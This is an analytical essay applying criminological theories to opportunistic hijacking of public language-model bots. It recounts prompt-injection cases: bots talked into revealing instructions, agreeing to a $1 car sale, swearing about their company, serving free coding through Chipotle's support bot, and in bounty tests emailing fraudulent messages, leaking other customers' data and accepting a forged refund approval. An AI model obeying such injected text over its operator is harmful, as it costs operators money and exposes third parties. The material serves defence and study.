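# Why publicly deployed language model bots attract opportunistic hijacking

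## Public language model bots, hijacking, and theories of criminal opportunity

A public bot is a language model system that strangers can interact with without being vetted by the operator, the company or person who deploys the bot and is responsible for it. Examples include the chat window on an airline's help page, a social media account that replies to anyone who mentions it, and a shop agent that quotes prices and takes orders. A language model is a program that learns statistical patterns from very large amounts of text and uses them to continue whatever text it is given.

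Hijacking a bot means getting it to serve the attacker's purpose instead of the operator's through what the attacker says to it. In an early case, in September 2022, a recruitment startup released a Twitter bot that used OpenAI's language model GPT-3 to answer any post about remote work. The programmer Simon Willison (2022) reported in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* that one user got the bot to recite its instructions, which were to take a positive attitude towards remote work. Another got it to threaten to overthrow the president if he did not support remote work. Willison's account does not suggest that these users had a quarrel with the startup or had known of it beforehand. Their hijacking was opportunistic, meaning that they acted on an opening they came across, with little planning and no prior interest in that operator.

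Criminologists have studied opportunistic behaviour like this for about half a century, and two of their theories fit it well enough to be worth testing on bots. Routine activity theory explains crime by the meeting of a willing person and an unprotected target. Situational crime prevention aims to change the setting so that fewer people act on the opportunity. Both use the word "offender" for a role, which many hijackers fill without breaking any law.

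Some other failures look like hijacking but are not. A support chat that invents a refund policy in reply to an honest question has made its own error, because nobody steered it there. Someone who steals the password to a company's reply account and posts through it has taken over the account without needing to talk to the bot. A person who jailbreaks a private assistant, which means talking it out of its developer's safety rules for personal use, may type exactly what a hijacker would, but no other business is speaking through that assistant and no bystander need ever see the result. The boundaries are not always clear. A customer who notices that a support chat gets refunds wrong, and then presses it for a wrong answer in the customer's favour, has moved from witnessing an error to hijacking.

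### Why instructions and messages run together

An operator usually sets up a public bot by writing instructions in ordinary language, such as "answer questions about our shoes," "be polite," and "offer no discounts." When a customer types a message, the software adds it to those instructions and passes the whole text to the model. The model processes the text as a single sequence of tokens, which are words and fragments of words, and produces a continuation.

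Willison's example is a translation service that consists of one line asking GPT-3 to translate the text that follows. If that text is an order to ignore the line and print something else, GPT-3 follows the order. Riley Goodside, who published the first examples, tried adding a warning to the instructions that the text might contain tricks, but the trick still worked. Willison proposed the name "prompt injection" for text from an outsider that a language model treats as instructions. An outsider can supply this text in a chat or through a web page or email that the bot reads.

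Prompt injection is named after SQL injection, an old attack in which a visitor types a fragment of a database command into a form field that expects something like a username. Programmers reliably prevent this by sending the command and the username to the database separately, so the database software handles the username purely as data. Willison hoped language models could similarly have one slot for instructions and another for the material to work on. OpenAI already offered a model with two such slots, but injection through the second slot still worked. By April 2023 Willison had concluded that real separation was extremely difficult, if not impossible, on the current architecture of language models. Developers now mark off the operator's part of the text and train models to give it priority, but the markers are part of the same sequence as everything else, and the priority is a learned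 tendency that can fail.

In *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks* (Schneier on Security, January 2026), the security technologist Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan compare prompt injection to a drive-through customer ordering a cheeseburger and also asking for the contents of the cash drawer. A human clerk easily refuses, because the clerk knows what the job involves and who is asking, and can fetch the manager if something seems wrong. A language model has to infer its role and who is asking from the text. The essay calls prompt injection unsolvable at one point, but elsewhere it makes the safer claim that nobody knows whether a model can be immune when trusted commands and untrusted input share a channel.

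Schneier and Raghavan also use "prompt injection" broadly enough to include jailbreaking, while Willison's narrower sense distinguishes the operator from the outsider. Much hijacking involves no prompt injection in either sense. A visitor who asks a shoe shop's bot for help with algebra homework isn't overriding any instructions if the operator never ruled algebra out. The model can do far more than the job requires, and the visitor gets some computing that the shop pays for.

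### Routine activity theory

In 1979, the American sociologists Lawrence Cohen and Marcus Felson published routine activity theory to explain why crime in the United States had risen so much since the late 1940s while most Americans were getting richer. The theory deals mostly with the circumstances in which crimes happen and very little with criminals. In this theory, a predatory crime, in which someone takes or damages what belongs to another, happens when three conditions meet in time and space: a motivated offender, meaning anyone inclined to commit the act if the opportunity arises; a suitable target, meaning a person, object or system that is worth attacking and within reach; and the absence of a capable guardian, meaning a person or mechanism whose presence would prevent or interrupt the attack.

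Crime can therefore rise while the number of people inclined to it stays the same. In *Situational Crime Prevention*, the British criminologist Ronald Clarke (1997) summarises how Cohen and Felson applied this idea to American burglary between 1960 and 1970. More people lived alone and more women took jobs, so more homes stood empty and unguarded during the day. Televisions and other electrical goods also became easier to carry, which made them better targets.

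Felson and Clarke (1998), in *Opportunity Makes the Thief*, report that the best predictor of the annual burglary rate was the weight of the smallest television on sale that year. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because many things moved steadily in one direction during those decades and any of them would track burglary to some extent. One of the two people reporting the finding also invented the theory. Still, the correlation has a plausible mechanism, since a burglar can carry off a small set but not a large one, and the emptying of homes also fits the theory.

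Felson and Clarke prefer the word "target" to "victim" because the victim is often absent from the crime. A television's owner, for example, is usually out when a burglar takes it. Bot operators are in a similar position because bots are meant to run unattended. A company that puts a bot on its website creates a new target, so hijacking can increase even if people are no more inclined to mischief than before.

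Guardians in this theory are mostly ordinary people rather than police officers. Felson and Clarke list a housewife, a doorman, a neighbour and a co-worker, who discourage theft by being present, often without knowing it. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Crime Analysis for Problem Solvers in 60 Small Steps* (2016), a manual for police analysts, also counts security devices as guardians. This matters for bots because software may be the only safeguard between a stranger and the model.

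Later criminologists noticed that people other than guardians also help prevent crime. In 1986 Felson added the "intimate handler", someone who knows a likely offender well enough to restrain him. The manual shows the enlarged theory as two triangles, one inside the other. The sides of the inner triangle are the offender, the target and the place, and each has a controller on the outer triangle. A guardian protects the target. A handler, such as a parent, a teacher, a friend or sometimes a probation officer, influences the offender. A place manager, such as a bar owner, a landlord or a flight attendant, is responsible for conduct in a particular location. When a crime happens, all the inner elements are present and all the outer ones are weak or missing.

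The roles apply loosely to bots. A platform that can suspend an attacker's account acts as a handler, though it doesn't know the attacker the way a parent would. The site that hosts the bot is the place manager. Some criminologists object that the elements have no shared place or time to meet online, but the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *The Problem Analysis Triangle* lists cyberspace among the places where incidents cluster.

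The triangle also helps sort repeated trouble by its source. John Eck and William Spelman distinguish "wolf" problems, in which the same offender attacks one target after another, from "duck" problems, in which many offenders attack the same target. In a "den" problem, different offenders meet different targets at the same badly managed place. Pure examples are rare, according to the manual. The remote work bot comes close to a pure duck problem. It stayed where it was while different people attacked it, most of them probably only once, so banning any one of them would have changed little.

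### Situational crime prevention

Situational crime prevention grew out of work by the research unit of the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry. In the 1960s and 1970s the unit studied programmes meant to reform offenders, and its results helped to discredit the idea that treatment worked. The researchers also noticed that whether a youth absconded or reoffended while living in a probation hostel or training school seemed to depend more on how the institution was run than on his personality or background. They reasoned that if misconduct could be prevented by changing how a hostel was run, perhaps it could be prevented in other settings by changing those too.

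Clarke, who worked in that unit, became the approach's main advocate. In *Situational crime prevention*, Clarke (1980) contrasted it with the conventional view that physical barriers merely suppress an impulse, which will come out on some other occasion. The 1997 definition covers measures that address highly specific forms of crime by managing, designing or manipulating the immediate environment as systematically and permanently as possible. These measures make the crime harder and riskier, or less rewarding and less excusable, in the eyes of a wide range of offenders.

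Crime categories need to be narrower than they might seem. Clarke cites Barry Poyner and Barry Webb, who studied domestic burglary in a British city and found two different crimes under one name. Burglars after cash or jewellery went on foot to older houses near the centre. Burglars after televisions and video recorders drove to newer suburbs, because they needed a car nearby to carry the goods. The older houses needed better protection at the point of entry, while the suburbs needed better surveillance of places where a burglar could park. "Bot hijacking" is probably too broad a category as well. People who want a funny screenshot, free computing or a refund may all send similar messages. A measure that stops one of these groups may not hinder the others.

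The method rests on the claim that opportunity causes crime, which many criminologists reject. They hold that the offender's disposition determines whether a crime happens, and that opportunity determines only when and where. Felson and Clarke reply that opportunity is a cause in a strong sense because no crime can occur without it. That argument doesn't settle the dispute by itself, since no crime can occur without an offender either. The experiments Felson and Clarke describe are more persuasive. In the 1920s, American researchers gave schoolchildren chances to cheat on tests, lie about it and steal coins from puzzles, and only a few children resisted every temptation. Other researchers left stamped, addressed letters in the street, and passers-by were less likely to post the ones that contained money.

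The police manual cautions that nobody can generalise from minor transgressions to robbery or car theft. For bots this limitation is almost an advantage, because tricking a shop's chat window into saying something rude is much closer to cheating on a school test than to robbing a bank.

There is plenty of evidence that the method works in practice, but it is selective. Felson and Clarke counted nearly a hundred evaluated successes by 1998. Clarke deliberately collected successes for his casebook, so neither source gives a failure rate.

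Clarke's list of techniques grew with the evidence, from 12 in 1992 to 16 in 1997. *Opportunities, Precipitators and Criminal Decisions* (Cornish and Clarke, 2003) introduced the present 25 and arranged them under five headings. The table below follows the grid in the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Twenty Five Techniques of Situational Prevention*. The last column gives online counterparts from *Bridging Information Security and Environmental Criminology Research to Better Mitigate Cybercrime* (Ife, Davies and colleagues, 2019), which matched the five headings to existing computer security measures.

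| Heading | The five techniques | Offline example | Online counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increase the effort | Harden targets; control access; screen exits; deflect offenders; control tools and weapons | Steering column locks | Automatic software patches |
| Increase the risks | Extend guardianship; assist natural surveillance; reduce anonymity; use place managers; strengthen formal surveillance | Two clerks in a convenience store | Identity checks at money transfer services |
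| Reduce the rewards | Conceal targets; remove targets; identify property; disrupt markets; deny benefits | Ink tags on merchandise | Backups that free ransomware victims from paying |
| Reduce provocations | Reduce frustration and stress; avoid disputes; reduce emotional arousal; neutralise peer pressure; discourage imitation | Rapid repair of vandalism | Swift removal of abusive posts |
| Remove excuses | Set rules; post instructions; alert conscience; assist compliance; control drugs and alcohol | "Shoplifting is stealing" signs | Clear, enforced rules on social networks |

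The headings overlap. For example, cleaning graffiti quickly reduces the writer's reward by denying them a display, and it also removes an example that others might copy. Cornish and Clarke concede that it is often hard to tell which situational cue a measure changed, and therefore why it worked.

### A rule for deciding whether to try

Situational prevention assumes that offenders choose, if only roughly. In the rational choice perspective, which Clarke developed with Derek Cornish, people commit crimes to get ordinary things such as money, status, sex and excitement, and they decide with little time and poor information. A short inequality expresses the idea for bots. A person tries to hijack a bot if

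p·R + A − c − q·S > 0

Here p is the chance of success, and R is the material reward, such as a discount or free computing. A is the value of the audience that sees the result, either on the spot or later in a screenshot. c is what an attempt requires, mostly time and trouble. q is the chance of being identified, and S is the sanction that would follow, perhaps a ban, a bill or embarrassment. The inequality is an illustration, and nobody has estimated its terms for real hijackers.

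Suppose a shopper wonders whether a shop agent would agree to an absurd discount (all numbers are invented). The discount is worth $20 and the shopper gives the attempt a one in ten chance, so p·R is $2. Entertaining friends in a group chat with the screenshot is worth another $3 to the shopper, who counts the effort of typing the message as a $1 loss. The shop might cancel the order and close the account, a loss of $50, but the shopper thinks the chance of that is one in a hundred, so q·S is $0.50. The total is 2 + 3 − 1 − 0.50 = $3.50. Because this is positive, the shopper tries.

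Without the group chat, the total falls to $0.50, which is barely enough to make hijacking worthwhile. If the shop then requires a login that doubles the effort to $2, the total drops to −$0.50 and the shopper doesn't bother. Doubling the sanction to $100 in the original case would lower the total by only another $0.50, because the shopper thinks the shop is very unlikely to act.

A is not multiplied by p in the formula, on the assumption that friends will laugh whether the bot stiffly refuses or gives in. If only success is funny, A must be multiplied by p, and the shopper's total falls to $0.80.

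Three of the five headings correspond to terms in the rule. Increasing effort raises c and usually lowers p, increasing risk raises q, and reducing rewards lowers R or A. The rule has no term for provocations or excuses.

Clarke and Cornish drew decision diagrams and avoided equations of this kind, partly because of problems with the economist Gary Becker's mathematical model of crime. Clarke complained that such models mostly left out rewards without a cash equivalent, lumped very different crimes together and needed data that nobody had. He also objected that they treated offenders as careful calculators, when much crime is opportunistic and reckless. The term A partly addresses the first complaint, but the others apply fully to the rule.

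Every quantity in it also depends on the offender's perception. According to the police manual, the criminologist Martin Gill asked an experienced offender in prison whether he had thought he would get caught. The man found the question stupid, because he would not have committed the crime if he had expected to be caught. For him, q was zero when he decided to act, regardless of the police statistics.

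Impulse is harder to fit to the rule. *Characterising Cybercriminals* (Edwards, Williams and colleagues, 2022) reviews research on people who commit hacking, online fraud and similar offences, and finds some support for a link with low self-control, the tendency to act without weighing long-term consequences. It also lists curiosity among the motives. Much of the evidence comes from students and young people describing their own behaviour, and none of it concerns bots, but a curious person looking at an empty text box may not weigh up the options before typing. Ife and colleagues give a similar example of a user who stumbles on a fault in a website and is tempted to see where it leads. Habit doesn't fit the rule well either, because someone who has typed the same trick into a dozen bots will probably type it into the next one without making a fresh decision.

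The psychologist Richard Wortley raised a related objection to situational prevention as a whole, which led Cornish and Clarke to add the heading on provocations. Wortley argued that a setting can create the wish to offend as well as the chance, through cues, social pressure, weakened scruples or frustration, including frustration with failing equipment and services. If a support bot sends a customer round the same loop four times, the customer may start abusing it for reasons unrelated to R or A.

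Cornish and Clarke distinguished three kinds of offender. Predatory offenders arrive ready to offend and weigh only risk, effort and reward. Mundane offenders have scruples that an excuse can quiet, and provoked offenders are pushed into offending by the setting. Cornish and Clarke accepted that the last two kinds exist but doubted that they matter much. They kept the predatory offender as their default assumption because predatory offenders commit the serious and repeated crimes. This defence is weaker for public bots, where much of the trouble comes from people who had no plan a minute earlier and may never do it again. For these people, the rule is more useful for judging whether a change of setting will increase or reduce attempts than for predicting what any particular person will do.

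## What people who hijack public bots want

In the rule for deciding whether to try, R and A stand for what the hijacker hopes to gain, which varies widely. Reported cases suggest six motives: amusement and status, free computing, money, political display, abuse of a third person, and security research. The evidence for these motives is uneven, and the most systematic evidence is about people who attack language models in general, not just public bots.

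### What attackers told interviewers

For *Summon a Demon and Bind It*, Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2023) interviewed 28 people who deliberately provoke language models into abnormal output. They did the interviews in December 2022 and January 2023, in the first weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT. They approached the people who were most active in online discussions of such attacks, then asked them to suggest others. Participants included a penetration tester, several academics, an artist, some students and someone who did inventory at a cannabis farm. Most were men. The researchers had also approached twelve people who were not men, and four of them agreed to talk.

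The study used grounded theory, a method that builds categories from what participants say instead of starting from a hypothesis. The researchers asked people to attack a model live while sharing their screens. They recorded almost 27 hours of video, attached 265 labels to more than 2,000 passages, and then sorted the labels into groups. They give few counts, reasoning that 28 interviews can show the range of motives but not how common each one is. They use "most" to mean more than 14 people and "many" to mean between 7 and 13.

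Most participants attacked models in their own time and for its own sake. "Does it need a purpose? It's just fun!" one said. Another described wondering whether a model would do a particular thing, then spending an hour or two on an experiment he hadn't really meant to start. Many also worried about the harm language models might do if nobody publicly exposed their weaknesses. Asked about outside rewards, many mentioned credit from other enthusiasts or attention on social media, and one recalled a post that about 100,000 people had seen. Some attacked models for a living, and one hoped to find a job doing it.

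These answers are better evidence about people who hijack bots for fun than about people who do it to steal. Inie and colleagues recruited people who publish their attacks, and the researchers concede that participants would be unlikely to confess to anything illegal. Many of the examples also involve ChatGPT itself rather than a bot that another business has deployed, so they are jailbreaks, not hijackings.

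### Amusement, status and complaint

Fun and attention also explain much of what happened in December 2023 to one of the best-known public bots, a ChatGPT-based assistant on the website of a Chevrolet dealership in Watsonville, California. According to Gizmodo's *I’d Buy That for a Dollar*, "bored web users" discovered they could trick it into saying strange things. Chris Bakke got it to agree to sell him a car for $1 and announced the purchase on X. The Decoder's *People buy brand-new Chevrolets for $1 from a ChatGPT chatbot* describes another user, Colin Fraser, who posed as a manager and talked the price of a different car down from $18,633 to $17,300.

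Aharon Horwitz, head of Fullpath, which supplied the bot, told Business Insider that these visitors "came in looking for it to do silly tricks", according to Cut the SaaS's *Chatbot Case Study*. He said normal shoppers asked about brake lights and service appointments. Horwitz had a product to defend, but the visitors' behaviour supports him, since a buyer who seriously expected to collect a car for $1 would have had good reason to keep quiet about it.

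Hijacking a bot for amusement can also start with a grievance. In January 2024 Ashley Beauchamp, a musician in London, couldn't get the support chat of the delivery company DPD to put him through to a person. Fortune (2024) reports that he then asked it for a joke. The bot ended up swearing and writing a poem about how terrible DPD was. The failure of the service provoked him, which is consistent with Wortley's objection to situational prevention. Beauchamp complained on X that DPD had replaced its customer service chat with "an AI robot thing" and added a laughing emoji, so he seems to have been both annoyed and entertained.

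Protest against a company is easier to document than broader political display. United Nations University's *A Bold Leap into AI and a Quick Course Correction* discusses a prank in which someone ordered 18,000 cups of water from the fast-food chain Taco Bell's voice ordering system. The article calls it deliberate sabotage and a sign that customers resist dealing with AI. But it infers the motive from the act, and it also describes the prank as a social media skit, which suggests amusement. One of Inie and colleagues' participants had a plainly political aim. He wanted people to see that Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, did not have AI under control, though his complaint was with the model's maker rather than a business that had deployed it.

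### Free computing and ChipotlAI Max

Every answer from a language model costs somebody money, and a public bot gives answers for free. On 6 March 2026, a user of X advertised Amazon's support chat as a free way to use Claude, Anthropic's language model. Tom's Hardware reported that people had found it quite easy to make Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant, forget its purpose. Someone who takes up an offer like this may not care about an audience. For them, R in the rule is the price of the subscription they avoid.

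The most fully reported case involves Pepper, a bot that the American restaurant chain Chipotle launched in 2020 to take orders through Facebook Messenger. Pepper runs on Amelia, a conversation system from the software company IPsoft. According to Gizmodo's *Should You Hijack a Corporate AI Chatbot for Free Tokens?*, developers discovered in March 2026 that Pepper would also answer complex programming questions and write code.

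A developer named Maksim Soltan then worked out how the chat window exchanged messages with Pepper's servers, and wrote software that could send requests to them directly. He called it "free inference via fast food", inference being the work a computer does to produce a model's answer. Rob Dezendorf, a "creative technologist" in Brooklyn, took the joke further by connecting Pepper to OpenCode, a free programming assistant. He gave the result Chipotle's colours and named it ChipotlAI Max. Programmers who installed it could ask for code as usual, and their requests went to Chipotle's support bot.

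ChipotlAI Max is a borderline case of hijacking because Soltan's part of the work was ordinary reverse engineering. But the bot did the attacker's work in response to what people wrote to it, and nobody needed a stolen password.

Dezendorf told Gizmodo that other viral memes had given him the idea, and that he wanted to take it "all the way to the extreme". He had come to see "a weird truth" in the joke, because people want far more computing than they can afford. (Gizmodo puts the cheapest subscription to Claude Code, a mainstream coding tool, at $20 a month.) He also hoped Chipotle would find it funny enough to propose a marketing collaboration, but it had not. So the tool's maker mostly wanted an audience, and perhaps some business. The people who installed it may have wanted the free code, but no journalist seems to have asked them.

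The project reached the front page of Hacker News, a news site popular with programmers, on 2 June 2026. Latent Space's *Chipotlai Max* listed it with 63 stars on GitHub, which hosts its code. A star works roughly like a bookmark. By the afternoon of 4 June, Gizmodo counted 824 stars and dozens of forks, which are copies that other people can develop further. SourcePulse's *chipotlai-max by cyberpapiii* later listed 1,230 stars. These figures measure interest but don't show how many people ran the program or how many requests reached Chipotle.

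Dezendorf also invited others to repeat the trick, and his project page gave instructions for the support bots of Lowe's, Home Depot, Sephora and Expedia. In *ChipotlAI-Max* (2026), the education writer Stephen Downes, who found the project "pretty funny", added Nordstrom and IKEA to the list of targets.

Gizmodo reports that Chipotle responded by changing its product so that outside software could no longer use Pepper this way. The project page had predicted that Chipotle would sue and said it would be worth it, but the company had not sued by 4 June.

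#### What is confirmed

Accounts of the March screenshots conflict. CX Foundation's *Chipotle's Customer Service AI Agent Goes Off the Rails* (2026) treats them as genuine, based on a LinkedIn post by Nishant Hooda, and says that Chipotle had fixed the bot by 24 March. Hooda stood to gain from the alarm because he runs Docket, which the article recommends to companies that want to test their bots. V8 Global's *The McDonald's AI Story Was Fake*, a blog post mainly about fabricated McDonald's clips, says that the Chipotle image was "confirmed Photoshopped" but gives no details. It also dates the affair to late 2024, more than a year too early.

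The events of June have better support. Soltan and Dezendorf published their software, Dezendorf discussed it on the record, and Gizmodo reported the company's countermeasure. But the project page described Pepper as "still live" weeks after the fix that CX Foundation reported, so either the fix was incomplete or one of the two accounts is wrong. Gizmodo also quotes nobody from Chipotle and describes no test of its own, so the evidence for how well Pepper could program comes only from people who found the hijacking funny.

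#### What the lawyers said

Some people online suspected a federal crime under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, which prohibits unauthorised access to protected computer systems. The legal experts who spoke to Gizmodo thought a violation highly unlikely, because Pepper and bots like it are free and open to the public. Joseph DeMarco, a cybercrime lawyer, pointed out that nobody had guessed a password. He compared the use of Pepper to taking too many free samples of cheese spread at Costco.

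Chipotle might have a better case under its terms of use, which forbid users to modify its services except as reasonably necessary to use them for their intended purpose. Yafit Lev-Aritz, a law professor at Baruch College, said rerouting a support bot into a coding tool does nothing for customer support. But she thought damages would be hard to quantify, since the service is public and the extra use barely affects Chipotle's costs. CX Foundation had warned in March that Chipotle risked spending significant sums on such requests. Neither gives a figure, and the cost depends on how many people used the tool.

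Lev-Aritz thought the main legal danger was that Dezendorf had invited others to copy him. By publishing a template and recording other people's contributions, Dezendorf had created evidence of intent, which could strengthen a case under the 1986 act. Each contributor would become part of the scheme, and each new target would be another company with a reason to sue. Dezendorf was more pessimistic than the lawyers, saying "It's definitely not legal." He advised people against following his example but left the choice to them. They all made these comments to a journalist, and nobody had sued.

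Free computing could also attract criminals. In *Váš firemní chatbot může pracovat pro hackery* ("Your company chatbot can work for hackers"), Brejlová reports a demonstration in Prague by Chema Alonso, a Spanish security researcher and a vice president of the internet company Cloudflare. A comic shop's bot refused his plain request for program code but complied when he reworded it. Alonso then showed how software could turn the bot into a general assistant for other users. He warned that criminals looking for AI tools might want such an assistant, which is plausible but still a forecast.

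### Money and harm to third persons

Some hijackers want something they can sell or spend, as the sellers of stolen Instagram names did. Others want a refund or a discount. A transcript alone often can't show whether money was the motive. Fraser's bargaining over the Chevrolet would look much the same if he had been a dishonest customer trying to hold the dealership to the price.

A hijacker may also use a bot against someone outside the conversation, as users of Grok's image editing did to people in photographs. One of Inie and colleagues' participants described a simpler version, in which users tricked social media bots into mentioning other people and being rude to them. "And now you're trolling people indirectly through a bot," the participant said. This kind of hijacker may not care about the bot's reputation. The bot is useful because it can reach the victim and because the abuse appears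 under the bot's name.

### Security research

Other people hijack bots to report how they did it. Many companies run bug bounties, which pay outsiders for security flaws they find within set rules. At DEF CON 34, a hacker conference in Las Vegas in 2026, Inti De Ceukelaire of the bug bounty company Intigriti described his attacks on AI customer service agents. Ayoub and De Ceukelaire (2026) report in *Hacking AI customer service agents* that the attacks earned more than $50,000 in a few weekends, without automated scanners. Intigriti profits from bug bounties, so it has an interest in making them sound lucrative, but even a fraction of that sum would far exceed the price of a coding subscription.

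One bot offered to email customers a transcript of their chat, and De Ceukelaire got it to send a stranger a fraudulent message from the company's support address. Other agents mistook him for a different customer and handed over that customer's data. Another agent accepted a forged exchange of messages as its employer's approval for a $4,200 refund.

Several of these attacks relied on flaws in the company's identity checks, as well as on persuading a model. Heaton (2026), in *Your chatbot can email people on your behalf. Who checked that?*, points out that even a bot immune to prompt injection could be misused if nobody verified who was asking. Ayoub and De Ceukelaire add that most security teams would not treat the simplest version of the transcript trick as an urgent flaw. It became serious once the attacker could also pose as the victim. Bounties therefore depend on a flaw's consequences,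 so Beauchamp's poem would probably have earned nothing.

*Pwn the Enterprise* reports an $8,000 bounty for similar work on agents that companies build with Microsoft's Copilot Studio. In a demonstration based on a customer service agent, the attacker extracted all the customer records the agent could reach.

A thief could have typed the same words as these researchers, but a bounty hunter gets the company's permission beforehand and reports to the company afterwards. Unpaid researchers often lack permission, and other people can use what they find. A participant in the interview study heard about a website that generated illustrated stories for children, and explained to the person who had shown it to him how an injection would work. That person tried it, and the site began to produce pictures of beheadings.

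### "It is only a bot"

Except for the bounty hunters, most of these people did something the operator would have forbidden, and few of them seem to have felt bad about it. In 1957 the American sociologists Gresham Sykes and David Matza proposed an explanation for how people can break rules without feeling bad. They argued that young delinquents mostly accept society's rules and feel guilty about breaking them, whereas many of their colleagues believed that delinquents had opposing values of their own. According to Sykes and Matza, delinquents use excuses to neutralise their guilt before the act, which makes the act possible. They called these excuses techniques of neutralisation.

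Sykes and Matza listed five techniques. An offender may deny responsibility ("I couldn't help it"), deny the injury ("nobody got hurt") or deny the victim ("they had it coming"). He may also condemn his condemners ("the police are worse") or appeal to higher loyalties ("I did it for my friends").

Hijackers who say "It is only a bot" overlook the operator, who pays for the computing and suffers the embarrassment, and anyone else who receives what the bot produces. They deny the injury, since an insult to a chat window hurts nobody's feelings, and the victim, since nobody is sitting at the other end. The excuse is persuasive because it is true of the bot itself.

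One participant in the interview study asked "who cares, right?" if a private chatbot produces something rude that only the user sees. He then condemned people who turn social media bots on others. That distinction is reasonable, but his attitude toward private chatbots becomes an excuse when someone applies it to a public bot, where another person is harmed.

The other techniques are also easy to recognise. Beauchamp could feel that DPD deserved the poem. Dezendorf spoke of programmers who could not afford the tools they needed, which resembles an appeal to higher loyalties. His remark that the project was "definitely not legal" fits the theory particularly well, because he accepted the rule he believed he was breaking.

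However, both men were speaking after the event, and Sykes and Matza claimed that the excuse comes before the act. A later remark can't show whether an excuse made the act possible or only justified it afterwards, a problem that research on the theory has faced for decades with ordinary crime. Inie and colleagues didn't ask their participants directly about harm, so their interviews can't settle the question for bots either. An operator could learn more by reminding half of its visitors, before they type anything, that a real business pays for each answer, and then comparing how often the two groups misuse the bot.

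### Are most hijackers opportunists?

The cases above are opportunistic to different degrees.

| Case | How the person found the opening | Planning | Prior interest in the operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPD, 2024 | The bot failed to help him | Little | A customer with a query |
| Chevrolet dealership, 2023 | For many, probably through other people's posts | Little | None reported |
| ChipotlAI Max, 2026 | Viral posts | Reverse engineering and a finished program | None reported |
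| De Ceukelaire's bounties, 2026 | Deliberate search | A few weekends of expert work | The prospect of a bounty |

Beauchamp is the clearest opportunist, because he was a customer who had come about a parcel and not to attack the bot. The Chevrolet visitors are less clearly opportunists, since by Horwitz's account they arrived with tricks in mind. Dezendorf happened to see an opening and then put real work into exploiting it, while De Ceukelaire went looking for openings. Outside the professional teams, most people in the interview study estimated that a single attack took them between 15 minutes and an afternoon. Each attack therefore involved little planning, but they carried out attacks repeatedly as a hobby.

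Nearly all hijackers are indifferent to whose bot they use, so having no enemies does little to protect an operator. Dezendorf was as willing to use a hardware shop's bot as a restaurant's. *Pwn the Enterprise* found more than 3,500 Copilot Studio agents on the open internet, any of which might have suited a hijacker.

We can't tell from the known cases whether most hijackers are opportunists in the full sense, because those cases are a badly skewed sample. Jokers are more likely to publicize their successes than thieves, who try to hide theirs. Suppose, using invented numbers, that people hijack bots 50 times for fun and 50 times for money. If half of the jokers post a screenshot and one theft in fifty comes to light, the public record will contain 25 jokes and one theft. About 96 per cent of known hijackings will then be for fun, although the true share is 50 per cent. Failed attempts are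 also missing from the record, except when someone shared the bot's refusal because it was funny.

Operators hold much of the missing data in their chat logs. Horwitz could contrast the pranksters with normal shoppers because his company could see what both groups typed, but his published remarks give no numbers. Useful figures would include the share of visitors who try to hijack a bot, how many of them try only once, and whether they arrived from a link in somebody's post. Their first messages would be even more useful. A visitor who asks about a parcel and tries to hijack the bot ten minutes later probably noticed the opportunity during the chat, while one who starts with a practised trick already knew it on arrival.

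Academic research has only partly filled the gap. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) reports interviews with researchers who study attacks on language models. Some had gathered forum discussions or real conversations to see what people do outside the laboratory. But according to the paper, most studies in the field still examine single prompts, which can't show how an ordinary conversation turned into an attack. Logs would not reveal every motive either, since a request for free code looks the same whether the sender wants the code or a screenshot to share.

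## What makes a public bot an easy and worthwhile target

If hijackers seldom care whose bot they use, they must choose mostly on the basis of the bot's own characteristics. In routine activity theory, which Cohen and Felson proposed in 1979, a target's suitability depends on its value, its inertia, its visibility and the offender's access to it. Criminologists still use this list, often under the acronym VIVA. It was meant for targets such as televisions, wallets and people walking home, so parts of it need adapting to chatbots.

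### Value, inertia, visibility and access

Value means what the target is worth to the offender, whatever its price. Felson and Clarke gave the example of a record shop where thieves take the latest Garth Brooks CD and leave a Beethoven CD that costs the same. A bot's value also varies from one hijacker to the next. For someone after free computing, a single answer is worth almost nothing. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) gives a price of $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written. At those rates, reading 2,000 tokens and writing 500 costs 3.6 cents, and a shop's bot probably runs on something cheaper. Free computing is only worth having in bulk, which takes software like ChipotlAI Max. In *When AI Meets the Web*, a study of chatbots on public websites, Kaya, Landerer and colleagues (2025) cite reports that criminals have hijacked cloud-based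 language model systems and resold access to them.

The idea of value fits jokers less well, because much of what they gain depends on how well people know the company, not on the bot itself. A poem by DPD's bot about how terrible DPD is amuses people who have waited for a DPD parcel. The same kind of poem from an unknown shop's bot would amuse hardly anyone, even if both bots ran on the same software. For thieves, value depends more on what the operator lets the bot do, so a bot that can issue refunds is worth more than one that only answers questions.

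Inertia covers the size and weight of goods and, when the target is a person, the ability to resist an attacker. Bots are hard to compare to goods because their answers weigh nothing, and the hijacker takes only a copy of some text while the operator keeps the bot. The closest equivalent to weight is a limit on use. When Kaya and colleagues checked 200 randomly chosen sites in September 2024, they found 37 bots that appeared on the page but didn't work, 13 of them because the operator's OpenAI account had run out of quota. Customers or hijackers could have used up the quota, or the operator may not have paid a bill.

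The comparison with a person's resistance is better, since some bots are harder to persuade than others. This kind of inertia lowers p in the rule for deciding whether to try.

Visibility means that offenders can see the target or know it is there. Operators want customers to find their bots, so they put a chat bubble in the corner of every page. Software can also find bots. Kaya and colleagues found more than 10,000 by searching an archive of the web for the traces that chatbot plugins leave in a page's code. Only 7.5 per cent of the sites with these bots were among the million most popular on the web. Someone who searches can find the bots on obscure sites, but people who hijack on impulse will mostly come across those on busy ones.

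A bot's chat bubble doesn't show visitors what makes the bot worth attacking, such as which model is behind it, what instructions the operator wrote, or which other software it can use. Hijackers usually find these things out by testing the bot or from someone who already has.

Access is how easily an offender can reach the target and get away afterwards. An attacker can reach a public bot without breaking in, often without logging in, and needs no escape route. Operators can't restrict access as freely as a householder can lock a door, because the bot is meant to serve strangers. But reaching the text box doesn't give an attacker access to everything behind it, and much of computer security consists of keeping the two kinds of access separate.

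### What a drive-through worker has and a bot lacks

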